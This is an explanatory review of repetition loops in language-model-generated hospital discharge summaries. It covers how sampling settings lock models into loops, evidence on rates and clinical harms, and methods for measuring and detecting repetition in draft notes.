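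Common settings can lock a token whether temperature or top-p is applied first. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of clinical question answering, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 to reflect typical real-world use. If temperature is applied first, these settings are certain to lock a token once the model gives it a probability of about 0.79. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 when its Qwen3 models answer without reasoning first, which lowers that threshold to about 0.73. Qwen also warns against greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions", but its recommended settings don't rule them out.

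A loop continues most easily under greedy decoding, because the token that continues it only has to be the most probable one, even if its probability is 0.31 and the next token's is 0.30. The newborn intensive care system in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* decodes this way, since it runs at a temperature of 0.

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.1, the token that continues a loop becomes the only choice when it is more than ten times as probable as any other token. This could happen at a probability of 0.6 if every other token were below 0.06. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) explains that min-p is meant to be strict when the model is confident and lenient when it is unsure. That is reasonable in ordinary text, but in a loop the confidence comes from the repetition, so min-p is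 strictest when a different token is needed to end the loop.

### How many spans locked

Chen and Wang studied eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They tested each model on 150 spans of text, drawn from English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences and a few handwritten dialogue lines, list items and pieces of code. They repeated each span up to 200 times and counted it as locked if every token in the last ten copies was locked.

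Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of spans locked under top-p 0.9, and 85% to 100% locked under min-p 0.1. No span locked on any model under unrestricted sampling. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p made spans lock earlier on all eleven models.

The researchers measured these rates on text they had already repeated many times, so the rates don't show how often a real loop repeats that many times. To estimate this, Chen and Wang calculated the chance that a loop with three copies would continue to the end of the test under top-p 0.9. The table shows the results for five of the models.

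| Model | Spans locked at the end | Chance of getting there from three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 0.1% |

Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies before half of the Wikipedia sentences had every token at a probability of 0.9 or above. A few slow tokens caused most of the delay, since the typical token passed 0.9 after a single copy. Gemma-2-9B eventually locked on nearly all spans, but it would almost always have left the loop before that happened. The share of locked spans is therefore a poor guide to a model's risk, and a hospital comparing models would learn more from the chance that a loop survives once it reaches three copies.

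### Structured text, prose and loops without a lock

Chen and Wang also let models write freely, with up to 3,000 tokens per answer. They counted a loop when a span of at least four tokens appeared at least five times in a row and the repeated text covered at least 60 tokens. Twenty-four prompts asked for structured text, such as tables, lists, logs and JSON data, and 12 asked for prose. Each model answered every prompt 15 times with its developers' recommended sampling settings.

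Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured answers and none of its prose answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 16% and 7%. Three other models wrote only structured text, and their rates ranged from 1% for Gemma-2-9B to 34% for Phi-4-mini. Once a loop started, it usually continued until the answer reached the output limit. This happened in 59 of the 75 structured answers in which Qwen3-4B looped and 54 of Llama's 58.

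Locks don't explain all of these endless loops. The table shows how many of the 360 structured answers looped to the limit when the researchers removed top-p and the other cutoffs, which made locks impossible.

| Settings | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the developers | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no cutoff | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 24 | 0 |

Removing the cutoffs helped only a little at a temperature of 0.6. Without them, the models could leave a loop at any token, but the chance was so small that they often reached the limit first. After 200 copies of the repeated span, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy under unrestricted sampling was about one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B but only one in 6,300 for Qwen3-8B. A hospital that turns off top-p may therefore still get notes that loop.

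A very low temperature can nearly lock a model into a loop. The Llama 3 system in *Automated generation of discharge summaries* used a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 1,000 new tokens. At that temperature, a token that was four times as probable as its only rival becomes 4⁵, or 1,024, times as probable, so its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.999. If every token in a repeated 12-token line had this probability, the model would repeat the line over 80 more times on average, about as many as fit within the limit.

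Higher temperatures make loops easier to leave, but they can damage the rest of the text. At a temperature of 1 without cutoffs, Llama-3.1-8B no longer looped until it reached the limit, but it produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%. Qwen3-4B improved slightly, from 34% to 40%. Omissions like these could leave drugs out of a medication list.

Farid found a similar conflict in much smaller models. When GPT-2 was in a loop, it typically had an 89% chance of staying there until the end of a 320-token text at a temperature of 0.31, and a 6% chance at 0.75. But most of its free text passed automatic tests of repetition and coherence only near 0.8. At 0.6 and 0.9, less than a quarter passed. Larger Pythia models needed higher temperatures to leave their loops, so a hospital can't use one model's safe temperature for another.

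The analysis of locks also does not cover repetition in which the wording changes, because this can happen without any token locking. Farid gave 18 arithmetic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. At a temperature of 0.2, the model never looped word for word, but in 13 cases it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens.

### Short lines in discharge summaries

Much of a discharge summary looks like the structured prompts Chen and Wang used, though they didn't test clinical notes. Rodrigues and Lopes asked commercial models to fill in labeled lines such as "Admission Date:" and "Chief Complaint:", and scored the results under 18 headings. Some of these sections, including the medications and laboratory results, are mostly lists, while the hospital course and the history of the present illness are closer to prose.

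Lists may loop more easily because their lines are so similar. After "Lisinopril 10 mg PO DAILY", few tokens in the next line are uncertain. The first token of the drug name largely determines the rest of the name, and "mg PO" is nearly certain. If the model generates lisinopril again, only the dose and frequency have much chance of differing from the previous line. If this is right, medication lists, laboratory tables and follow-up instructions should loop more often than the hospital course. Yue and colleagues' examples of repeated blood tests and INR instructions fit this prediction, though they are only illustrations.

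There is also reason to expect fewer loops in clinical lists. Chen and Wang's prompts asked for a set number of different items, which the models often failed to produce, and models tend to repeat themselves when they run out of answers. A medication list has no required number of items, so if the patient's drugs are all in the notes, the model can copy them and stop.

The closest hospital evidence is *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study from Lausanne, Switzerland. It tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which locked on every span in Chen and Wang's test. The researchers used greedy decoding with a limit of 8,000 tokens, enough for more than 600 copies of a 12-token line. They reported output lengths but no loop counts. Llama's summaries of 40 discharge letters averaged 316 words, with a 95% confidence interval of 276 to 357, when the researchers asked for about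 300. A single summary that looped for 5,000 words would have raised the average by more than 100 words, so probably none did. However, these were short summaries of finished letters, and a full discharge summary with long lists would be a harder test.

Some hospitals can't adjust these settings. In the Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the company that supplied the record system chose and maintained the model, and the researchers couldn't configure or replace it. A hospital in that position could ask its supplier for the temperature, the cutoff rule, the order in which the software applies them, the output limit and any repetition penalty, since some penalties can end a loop. Without this information, the hospital can't tell whether a loop in one of its drafts could have ended.

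## Effects on readers and patients

No study appears to have isolated the harm that repetition in generated notes does to patients. Such harm is easy to imagine, though, and there is related evidence, mostly from ratings of whole summaries and from hospital records in which clinicians copied text by hand. The invented examples below return to the woman with pneumonia and an irregular heartbeat who goes home on the blood thinner apixaban.

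### A loop where the medication list should be

Suppose the woman took aspirin before her stay, and the hospital stopped it because aspirin and apixaban together raise the risk of bleeding. The model drafts her hospital course, starts repeating "Patient started apixaban on hospital day 3" and reaches the output limit before it gets to the discharge medications. A resident checks the draft and deletes the extra copies. The remaining text reads well, but it has no list of discharge medications. The woman's primary care doctor never learns that the hospital stopped the aspirin and renews it.

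The resident caught the loop but missed the omission, which was more dangerous. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that write notes from recorded conversations, points out that omissions are hard for reviewers to catch because they have to notice that something is missing. The repeated stent phrase that Yue and colleagues describe displaced a medication list in the same way. Their low token limit made this more likely, but a higher limit only helps if the model stops repeating itself before reaching it.

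### Second mentions that disagree

Now suppose the draft is complete. In the hospital course, the woman has a cardioversion, an electric shock that restores the heart's normal rhythm, on hospital day 3. A page later, the same cardioversion appears again, dated day 5. A cardiologist would probably conclude that she had two, and that the first one failed or didn't last. The cardiologist might then prescribe a stronger drug for a heart rhythm that had responded to a single shock.

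If both sentences gave the same date, the repetition would only be untidy, but the changed date makes it look like a second event. Models do give different dates for the same event, at least in separate drafts. For the transplant patient in Yue and colleagues' paper, the original Mamba2 model wrote that he went home on the fourth day after the operation, while the fine-tuned BioMamba model wrote that it was the third.

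In the closest documented case from a hospital tool, a summary written by GPT-4 reported the same adverse drug reaction twice and cited a different source each time. It was one of 147 summaries of patients' earlier notes in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed comments on them from ten physicians. The physician who reviewed the summary recognized the duplicate and remarked that the information was accurate. A hurried reader might have taken the two citations as evidence of two separate reactions.

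Only two of the comments were about redundancy, compared with 46 about missing information and 20 about confusing information. The physicians chose what to comment on, so these numbers don't show how often each fault occurred. Still, repetition seems to have been a minor complaint about this tool, which used the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

A second mention can also change a treatment. If the woman's instructions list 5 mg of apixaban twice a day and a later line lists 2.5 mg twice a day, neither line looks wrong, because the drug comes in both strengths. She might follow the second line and take half the intended dose, which would leave her less protected against a stroke. Durations can conflict too. Two models wrote warfarin plans for Yue and colleagues' orthopedic patient, one for four weeks and the other for two. If both plans had appeared in one note, the patient's doctor would have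 had to call the hospital or guess.

An exact loop carries little of this risk because every copy is identical. The risk is greater in scattered repetition, where the model rewrites the statement each time and can get a detail wrong.

### Padding around the one new fact

Repetition can also hide correct information. Suppose the woman's summary explains three times, in slightly different words, that her pneumonia improved on antibiotics. A sentence between the second and third explanations recommends another CT scan of her lung nodule in six months. Her doctor recognizes the repeated explanation, skips ahead and never orders the scan.

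In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025) note that people read faster but understand less when they skim. Their three eye-tracking experiments with medical students varied the legibility, context and accuracy of clinical texts but not repetition, so they can't show whether a repeated paragraph makes a reader start skimming.

Research on human-written records gives a better idea of the reading load. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, calculated that a physician who sees ten patients a day would have about 43,000 words of notes to review (about 85 pages), roughly half of it duplicated. They argue that overworked clinicians may give up on such records and miss findings that need follow-up, or waste time repeating treatments others have already tried.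 The inference is plausible, but it rests on the volume of text rather than a count of missed findings.

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) are more cautious in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. They found that outpatient notes grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018, but they write that longer and more repetitive notes are "not harmful per se". The extra text is a problem if it gets in the way of the note's purpose. By that standard, a hundred surplus words in a discharge summary would matter if they surrounded the only sentence about the nodule, even though they would add almost nothing to a day's reading.

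### Copies in later notes, bills and other models' input

Once a clinician signs the summary that lists two cardioversions, the second one becomes part of the woman's record. The cardiology clinic copies it into its own note, and a billing clerk may charge for two procedures. At her next admission, another model receives both documents, which appear to confirm each other.

A false statement repeated in a patient's notes can outweigh a true one. *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published by the US government's patient safety network, AHRQ PSNet, describes a 38-year-old man who came to hospital after a motorcycle crash. On days 5 to 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical examination findings, each filled in automatically from an earlier note, including the phrase "moves all extremities." On day 9, a nurse recorded that he couldn't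 move his legs. The team didn't repeat his MRI until day 13, when it showed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Surgeons operated immediately, but six months later he was still almost completely paralyzed below the base of the neck.

The copied phrase may not have caused the delay. In a commentary on the case, Scott MacDonald, a physician at UC Davis Health, considers whether the surgical team failed to examine the man at all or the nurse told the wrong team. He also cites a study in which attending physicians and residents opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes. If nobody on the team read the nurse's entry, either better progress notes or a phone call might have prevented the delay.

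A model that summarized this man's stay would have received six days of notes recording that he could move his limbs and very few recording that he couldn't. Some systems might not receive the nurse's entry. Carenzo and colleagues left some nursing notes out of their model's input because the project's physicians considered them less useful for a discharge summary. That may be sensible for most patients, but for this man it could have removed the only correct account.

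In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked the copied passages in 173 progress notes from an intensive care unit against drug records, orders and test reports. They found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. One note contained "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the previous 24 hours.

But copying didn't cause all the errors. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that appeared in the drug record but not in the plan, and a doctor can also leave things out when typing a new note. Only 58 of the 521 errors were outdated statements, the only kind that became more common as the share of copied text rose. A single reviewer checked only the copied passages, so the study can't show whether typed text had fewer errors. Grattan and colleagues also didn't assess whether any of the errors affected patients.

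In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025), all 22 clinicians and students interviewed at the same university agreed that copying can introduce errors. Some admitted that they had forgotten to update copied text. They also valued the tools, and one called them "a survival mechanism".

These findings only partly apply to generated notes. Copied text is often wrong because the patient's condition has changed since it was written. A model repeats itself within a single draft, seconds apart, so the repeated text hasn't had time to go out of date. But once a repeated or contradictory statement is in a signed note, clinicians can copy it forward like any other text. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that AI errors may be more uniform and less conspicuous than clinicians' own, and could therefore spread further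 before anyone notices.

Repetition in the record can also make the next summary less complete. The tool Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens, including both the notes and the summary. One physician complained that it had covered just two notes, and 27 comments concerned limits of this kind. Every copied paragraph in those notes left less room for other information. Newer models accept far more text, so this problem should become less common.

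*Following the money*, a 2013 study of copied text about lifestyle counseling, explains how a note's wording could affect billing. Under the American rules of the time, doctors could justify a higher fee by recording that counseling had taken up more than half of a visit. MacDonald notes that newer rules count all the time a clinician spends on a patient that day and no longer reward long lists of examination findings. The newer rules give clinicians less reason to pad a note, but they wouldn't prevent a clerk from billing twice for a procedure that appears under two dates.

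### How reviewers rated generated summaries

The most detailed safety ratings come from Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. They had a version of GPT-4 write the narrative part of the discharge summary for each of 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two attending physicians compared these with the versions the patients' physicians had written, without knowing which was which. The table gives average scores.

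| Measure | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in overall quality was small enough to be due to chance. The model's summaries were more concise but left more out, and omissions accounted for most of their extra errors. Errors in the generated summaries were typically no more dangerous than those in the physicians', but there were more of them, which may be why reviewers considered the generated summaries riskier overall. Their average risk score was still below 1 on a scale where 4 means potential for permanent harm. Six errors in the generated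 summaries and five in the physicians' reached that level.

Reviewers sorted errors into inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations (invented statements), so repetition had no category. A sentence that appeared twice could lower the concision score but wouldn't count as an error. A cardioversion recorded with two dates would probably count as an inaccuracy, and the results wouldn't show that the error began as a repeat. Long loops were probably not common, since the concision scores were high.

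*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch study, provides stronger evidence against loops in its own sample. Its definition of conciseness explicitly covered redundancy, and the median score was 5.0 out of 5 for the model, GPT-4o, and 4.5 for the physicians. The generated summaries averaged 124 words and the longest had 176, while the physicians' summaries averaged 204. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, so none of the 292 summaries can have looped until it reached the limit.

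But a text of 124 words leaves little room for repetition. The tool wrote only the hospital course, not the medication lists or laboratory tables, which may be more prone to loops. The researchers also excluded six cases in which the tool failed to generate a summary. If a loop caused any of those failures, the ratings wouldn't reflect it.

The Dutch reviewers also worked without the full patient record. This is realistic, since a primary care doctor often has only the summary, but it limited which errors the reviewers could detect. If a summary lists cardioversions on day 3 and day 5 but the patient had only one, a reviewer can't tell that from the summary alone.

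Smaller and newer studies also suggest that omissions are the main problem. The physicians who tested Carenzo and colleagues' system rated all nine final summaries clear and concise, and none high risk. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these, 25 had omissions, two had hallucinations and one could have caused moderate harm.

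Good ratings for hospital summaries don't necessarily apply to other notes. In a 2026 study reported by Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, primary care notes from 11 commercial AI tools scored below clinicians' notes in all ten areas of quality. The gaps were largest in thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

### Why the lack of incident reports proves little

There also appears to be no published incident report that attributes harm to repetition in a generated note. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records complaints from Kaiser Permanente clinicians in California about inaccurate notes from an AI tool but doesn't mention repetition.

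This would be more reassuring if hospitals looked for repetition. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated the possible harm from errors in 356 generated notes, using a form with categories for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A physician who found a repeated instruction would have had to call it an accidental inclusion or leave it out. At least one safety framework does treat repetition separately. It lists duplications, hallucinations, omissions and misattributions as the four most important risks of generated notes, according to a summary from X-on, a British supplier.

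Staff can also fail to connect an error with the software. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* notes that patients and clinicians may not know when AI has influenced care, which makes AI errors hard to recognize and report. If the woman's doctor renewed her aspirin and she had a bleed, the hospital might record a medication error without anyone checking the deleted part of the draft.

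To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would need summaries that are otherwise identical. They could give some clinicians a version without repetition, others a version with a loop, and others a version in which a second mention changes a date or dose. They would then ask the clinicians which procedures the patient had and which drugs to continue. The number of wrong answers would be a better measure of the danger than a conciseness score.

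### Obvious loops and fluent errors

Loops are arguably among the safer faults a model can have, because they are easier to notice than the fluent but false statements that Ivgi and colleagues found models producing instead.

Experiments show that reviewers can miss errors in fluent text. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 50 generated drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced left it in. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a test in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference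 service, 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't deal with the errors adequately.

People can still prevent a great deal of harm by reviewing notes. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced with speech recognition, in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review takes time, about 4.5 minutes per note in one simulation, and not everyone makes many changes. Of the 141 British GPs using such tools in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% corrected nearly all their generated notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* warns that reviewing many generated notes could tire clinicians and lead them to miss mistakes.

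The argument that loops are safe is therefore strongest when the note is otherwise complete and a clinician reads it before signing. If the loop used up the output limit, the reviewer also has to notice what is missing. A resident who finds a loop should probably generate a new draft or check every section against the record, instead of just deleting the extra copies.

The argument doesn't apply when a note repeats a statement with a subtly changed detail, because that is itself a fluent error. Each sentence about the cardioversion is plausible, and only a reader who remembers the first date will notice that the second differs. Even clinicians looking for redundancy can disagree about it, as the two reviewers in the *MamaReason* study often did. Nobody seems to have tested how often reviewers catch this kind of error in a discharge summary. This form of repetition is probably the most dangerous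 for a patient whose note contains it, but there is no good estimate of how often it occurs.

### Loops that someone provokes on purpose

People can also build inputs that make a model keep writing, often in a loop, until something stops it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a security risk because the wasted computation costs the provider money and can make the service slow or unavailable for other users. Ordinary use can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose service broke down at times after launch because traffic was heavy and each answer took a lot of computation. In a hospital, such an attack could delay discharge summaries even if it didn't alter any patient records. An output limit restricts the computation each request can use, but a limit that is too low will also cut off long summaries that contain no loop.

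## Measuring and catching repetition in a draft note

Software can check every draft for repetition before a clinician reads it, but it has to allow for wording that belongs in the note.

### Four measures and two short passages

The repeated-4-gram rate from the BioMamba study and the rep-2 scores of training texts are both versions of one measure, rep-n:

rep-n = 1 − (unique n-word runs ÷ all n-word runs)

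Distinct-n is the share of runs that are unique, so for any one text it equals 1 minus rep-n. The unique-word ratio, also called the type-token ratio, is the same calculation for single words. The compression ratio is a text's compressed size divided by its original size, so a low ratio means the text is repetitive. Arihisa and colleagues calculated it with DEFLATE, the compression method used in ZIP files.

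Six copies of "Please have your INR checked on" have a rep-4 of 0.82, since only 6 of their 33 four-word runs are different.

Now take a correct list of four drugs:

> Lisinopril 10mg take one tablet by mouth daily
> Atorvastatin 40mg take one tablet by mouth daily
> Amlodipine 5mg take one tablet by mouth daily
> Sertraline 50mg take one tablet by mouth daily

This list has 32 words and 29 four-word runs, since a run can start at any word except the last three. Four unique runs start at the drug names and four at the doses. The instruction adds three more, which are the same in every line. Another nine cross from one line to the next. That makes 20 unique runs, so rep-4 is 1 − 20/29, or 0.31, even though the list contains no error.

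| Measure | INR loop | Correct drug list |
|---|---|---|
| Rep-4 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Rep-2 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Unique-word ratio | 0.17 | 0.44 |

A single threshold for the whole note won't work. Two copies of the INR phrase have a rep-4 of 0.33, which should raise concern in a paragraph of follow-up instructions but is normal in a medication list. Longer lists of this form score slightly higher, approaching 0.375.

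Conversely, scoring the whole note at once can hide a loop. If 500 words without repeated runs precede the six INR copies, rep-4 for the full text is only 0.05. Software should therefore score each section separately, or move a window of perhaps 40 words through the text. A hospital could set each threshold from its own records, for example by flagging a medication list only if it scores higher than 99% of the lists its clinicians wrote.

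Even a well-chosen threshold will miss a single duplicate drug. In a list of 13 such lines, replacing the last line with a copy of the first raises rep-4 only from 0.36 to 0.38. It is much easier to compare the drug names and flag any that appear twice.

### What the other measures miss

The unique-word ratio ignores word order, and it varies with text length, which makes studies hard to compare. Yue and colleagues report ratios of 0.72 to 0.78 for drafts that averaged about 75 words, while the commercial models that Rodrigues and Lopes tested scored about 0.5 on whole discharge summaries.

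Missing text can also distort this ratio. When Rodrigues and Lopes scored each section separately, they used an empty text for any missing section. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratio for follow-up instructions was 91% with a plain prompt and 42% when the prompt included an example summary. Its BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to the physician's version, also fell from 49% to 30%. Missing sections probably explain much of the drop in both scores.

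The compression ratio doesn't require choosing a run length, and it works for languages such as Japanese that don't put spaces between words. But very short texts hardly compress, and a well-formatted medication list compresses easily. The ratio also doesn't show where the repetition is.

All four measures can miss a statement repeated in different words. Arihisa and colleagues therefore measured the average similarity between sentences in a note. But a note with 40 sentences has 780 pairs, so one identical pair changes the average by about 0.001 at most. Software that looks for duplicates should examine the most similar pairs instead.

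### Detecting direct succession

A loop detector looks for copies that follow one another directly. In a loop with a span of 12 tokens, every token after the first copy matches the one 12 places earlier. For each possible span length, the detector compares each token with the one that many places back and counts the consecutive matches.

Chen and Wang's detector looked for spans of 4 to 400 tokens that appeared at least 5 times in a row, with the copies totaling at least 60 tokens. The correct drug list above wouldn't trigger it, because each new drug name interrupts the match.

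With the 60-token minimum, a 12-token line counts as a loop after 5 copies, but a 6-token phrase needs 10. If the INR phrase is six tokens long, six copies cover only 36 tokens, so the detector misses them.

A looser rule of three copies and 30 tokens would catch this loop. When Chen and Wang applied that rule to 1,780 answers generated with the developers' recommended settings, they found 309 loops instead of 233. The looser rule will also flag some correct text, such as three identical lines in a table of daily findings. It is probably still the better choice for a discharge summary, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary check, while a missed loop could displace the medication list.

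Numbering can also hide a loop. The Gemma 4 model that wrote "Volans" 41 times numbered every line, so an exact comparison would find no repeated span. The detector could ignore line numbers, but it shouldn't ignore all numbers, because two correct lines may differ only in a dose or date.

No setting of this kind will catch a statement made twice on different pages. There are only two copies, and other text separates them.

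Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, used a different rule for models that transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted an output as a failure only if it reached its token limit and contained repeated runs of words. Among the models they ran themselves, failure rates on 496 pages ranged from 0.2% to 52%.

This rule wouldn't flag a long medication list that ends normally, but it would miss any loop that ends before the draft reaches the token limit. The token limit also has to be high. Cardoso and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and few pages should need that many. With the 128 tokens that Yue and colleagues allowed, many drafts would reach the limit without looping, so the rule would depend almost entirely on the count of repeated words.

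A model can loop rarely and still transcribe inaccurately. One small Qwen model looped on only 0.6% of the pages before fine-tuning, but its transcriptions scored 0.55 out of 1 for accuracy. After fine-tuning, it looped on 3.2% and scored 0.82.

### Why ROUGE and BLEU don't reveal loops

Most studies of generated summaries report overlap scores, which compare a draft with the clinician's version. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the clinician's wording appears in the draft. BLEU measures how much of the draft's wording appears in the clinician's version and lowers the score of drafts that are too short.

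Suppose the clinician wrote "Have your INR checked on Monday". One copy of "Please have your INR checked on" contains five of those six words, so its word-level ROUGE recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Six copies contain the same five words, so recall stays at 0.83 despite the repetition.

BLEU penalizes the extra copies because it counts a word as a match only as many times as it appears in the clinician's version. The share of matching words falls from 5/6 to 5/36. But 31 words of correct advice in different wording would lower the score just as much, so a low BLEU score isn't enough to tell that a draft contains a loop.

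A high BLEU score doesn't rule out repetition. In the study by Rodrigues and Lopes, the original Llama 2 had the best BLEU score of the open models, 1.30% compared with 0.20% for Mistral. It also beat GPT-4 and came second only to Gemini with an example in the prompt. Yet it had the lowest unique-word ratio and the lowest marks from the clinician.

The researchers suggest that Llama 2 scored reasonably well because it used medical terms. Length may also have helped, because BLEU penalizes drafts that are shorter than the physician's summary. It multiplies their scores by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the physician's summary and c is the length of the draft. The physicians' summaries averaged about 2,080 words. Compared with a summary of that length, a 500-word draft would keep 4% of its score and a 1,500-word draft would keep 68%. A repetitive draft could therefore score higher than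 a concise one.

ROUGE, an overlap score, ranked Llama 2 last in this comparison, so such scores have some use. But SummaC, a factual consistency score that checks whether the source text supports the sentences in a draft, rated Llama 2 above Mistral and above GPT-4 with a plain prompt. SummaC can miss repetition because the source still supports a sentence when it appears a second time.

ROUGE scores can be just as misleading for single drafts. The INR draft in Yue and colleagues' paper scored 11.76 on ROUGE-1, above its model's average of 9.99 on that task. The draft that repeated the stent description scored 10.85, about twice its model's average of 5.33. A hospital that used ROUGE to sort these drafts would have rated both looping drafts as better than average.

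When Arihisa and colleagues grouped Japanese notes by the overlap scores BLEU or ROUGE-L, physicians' and models' notes were mixed together, although the models' notes were more repetitive. Studies that report overlap scores should therefore also report a repetition measure and a loop count.

### Monitoring the model while it writes

Software can find an exact loop during generation from the text alone, by running the loop detector every few tokens. Some researchers have instead tried to detect problems from the model's internal numbers, which might also reveal repetition when the wording changes.

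Token probabilities seem a natural choice because they rise in a loop. But Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, show that one obvious way of using them fails. It adds up this quantity at each step:

D = log p + H

Here p is the probability of the chosen token, and H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the choice was beforehand. D averages zero when the software draws tokens at random from the model's distribution. In a loop, the chosen token has a probability close to 1, so log p and H are close to zero, and so is D. The sum therefore barely changes, and the monitor doesn't flag the loop.

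The researchers tested this monitor on artificial sequences, 100 of each type. It raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy sequences but only 42% of the confident loops, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart.

Their replacement combines two signals at every token:

a = 0.7r + 0.3u

The first signal, r, is the share of recent text made up of repeated runs of words, and u measures sudden rises in uncertainty. The score a can't exceed 1. A running total rises when a is above a baseline and falls when a is below it, but never drops below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level, so a brief repeat has little effect.

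This version caught every artificial loop and raised no alarm on healthy sequences, but the researchers had built both kinds of sequence to show the difference. Its results on real text were much weaker. The researchers ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 school mathematics problems, at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit version. With a baseline of 0.15, the monitor raised an alarm on about 94% of answers. They then raised the baseline to 0.41, a level that 90% of the tokens in successful answers stayed below. About 60% of the alarms now came from failed answers, compared with an overall failure rate of 38%.

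Four in ten alarms were still false, and most of the others didn't indicate loops. Severe loops appeared in only 1% of the compressed model's answers, and running out of tokens was a far more common failure. Repeated runs of words could make up more than 60% of a correct answer, because mathematical reasoning reuses expressions.

A medication list would have the same problem. In the four-drug list above, the repeated instruction makes up six of every eight words. If r is 0.75, the first part of the score alone is 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53, which is above the baseline of 0.41. The running total would therefore rise throughout a correct list. A hospital would need a separate baseline for each section here too.

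### A classifier for the model's internal state

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, detected repetition from a model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token. They collected 1,000 reasoning texts from each model, split them into paragraphs, and used a second model to convert each paragraph into numbers that represent its meaning. They marked paragraphs that were almost identical to an earlier one, then trained a simple classifier to recognize, from the hidden state at the end of a paragraph, whether the model had started repeating itself.

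The table shows how often the classifier was right for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model:

| Questions | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| Harder mathematics | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| 2025 mathematics contest | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 93.5% | 93.8% |

The classifier was therefore wrong about 6% to 22% of the time. It did worst on those contest answers, where only about 11% of the paragraphs were near-copies of earlier ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything might have been right more often.

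To reduce false alarms, the software stops the model only after the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row as repetitive. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of normal paragraphs and its errors are independent, a normal text of 40 paragraphs still has about a 9% chance of an unnecessary stop.

This classifier would probably have missed the INR loop because it runs only at the blank line that ends a paragraph, and the model never finished the sentence. It also has to be retrained for each model and needs access to the hidden state, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally provide. For exact loops in a discharge summary, comparing tokens is simpler and more reliable. A classifier might be worth adding for notes that restate the same point in new words, but someone would first have to train and test it on clinical text.

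### From an alarm to a usable draft

Once a detector finds a loop, the software can respond in five steps.

1. **Stop the model.** Every further copy wastes computation and makes the loop harder to leave. Cardoso and colleagues found that a single looping request could nearly double the processing time and cost of a group of requests, because it occupied memory that the others needed.

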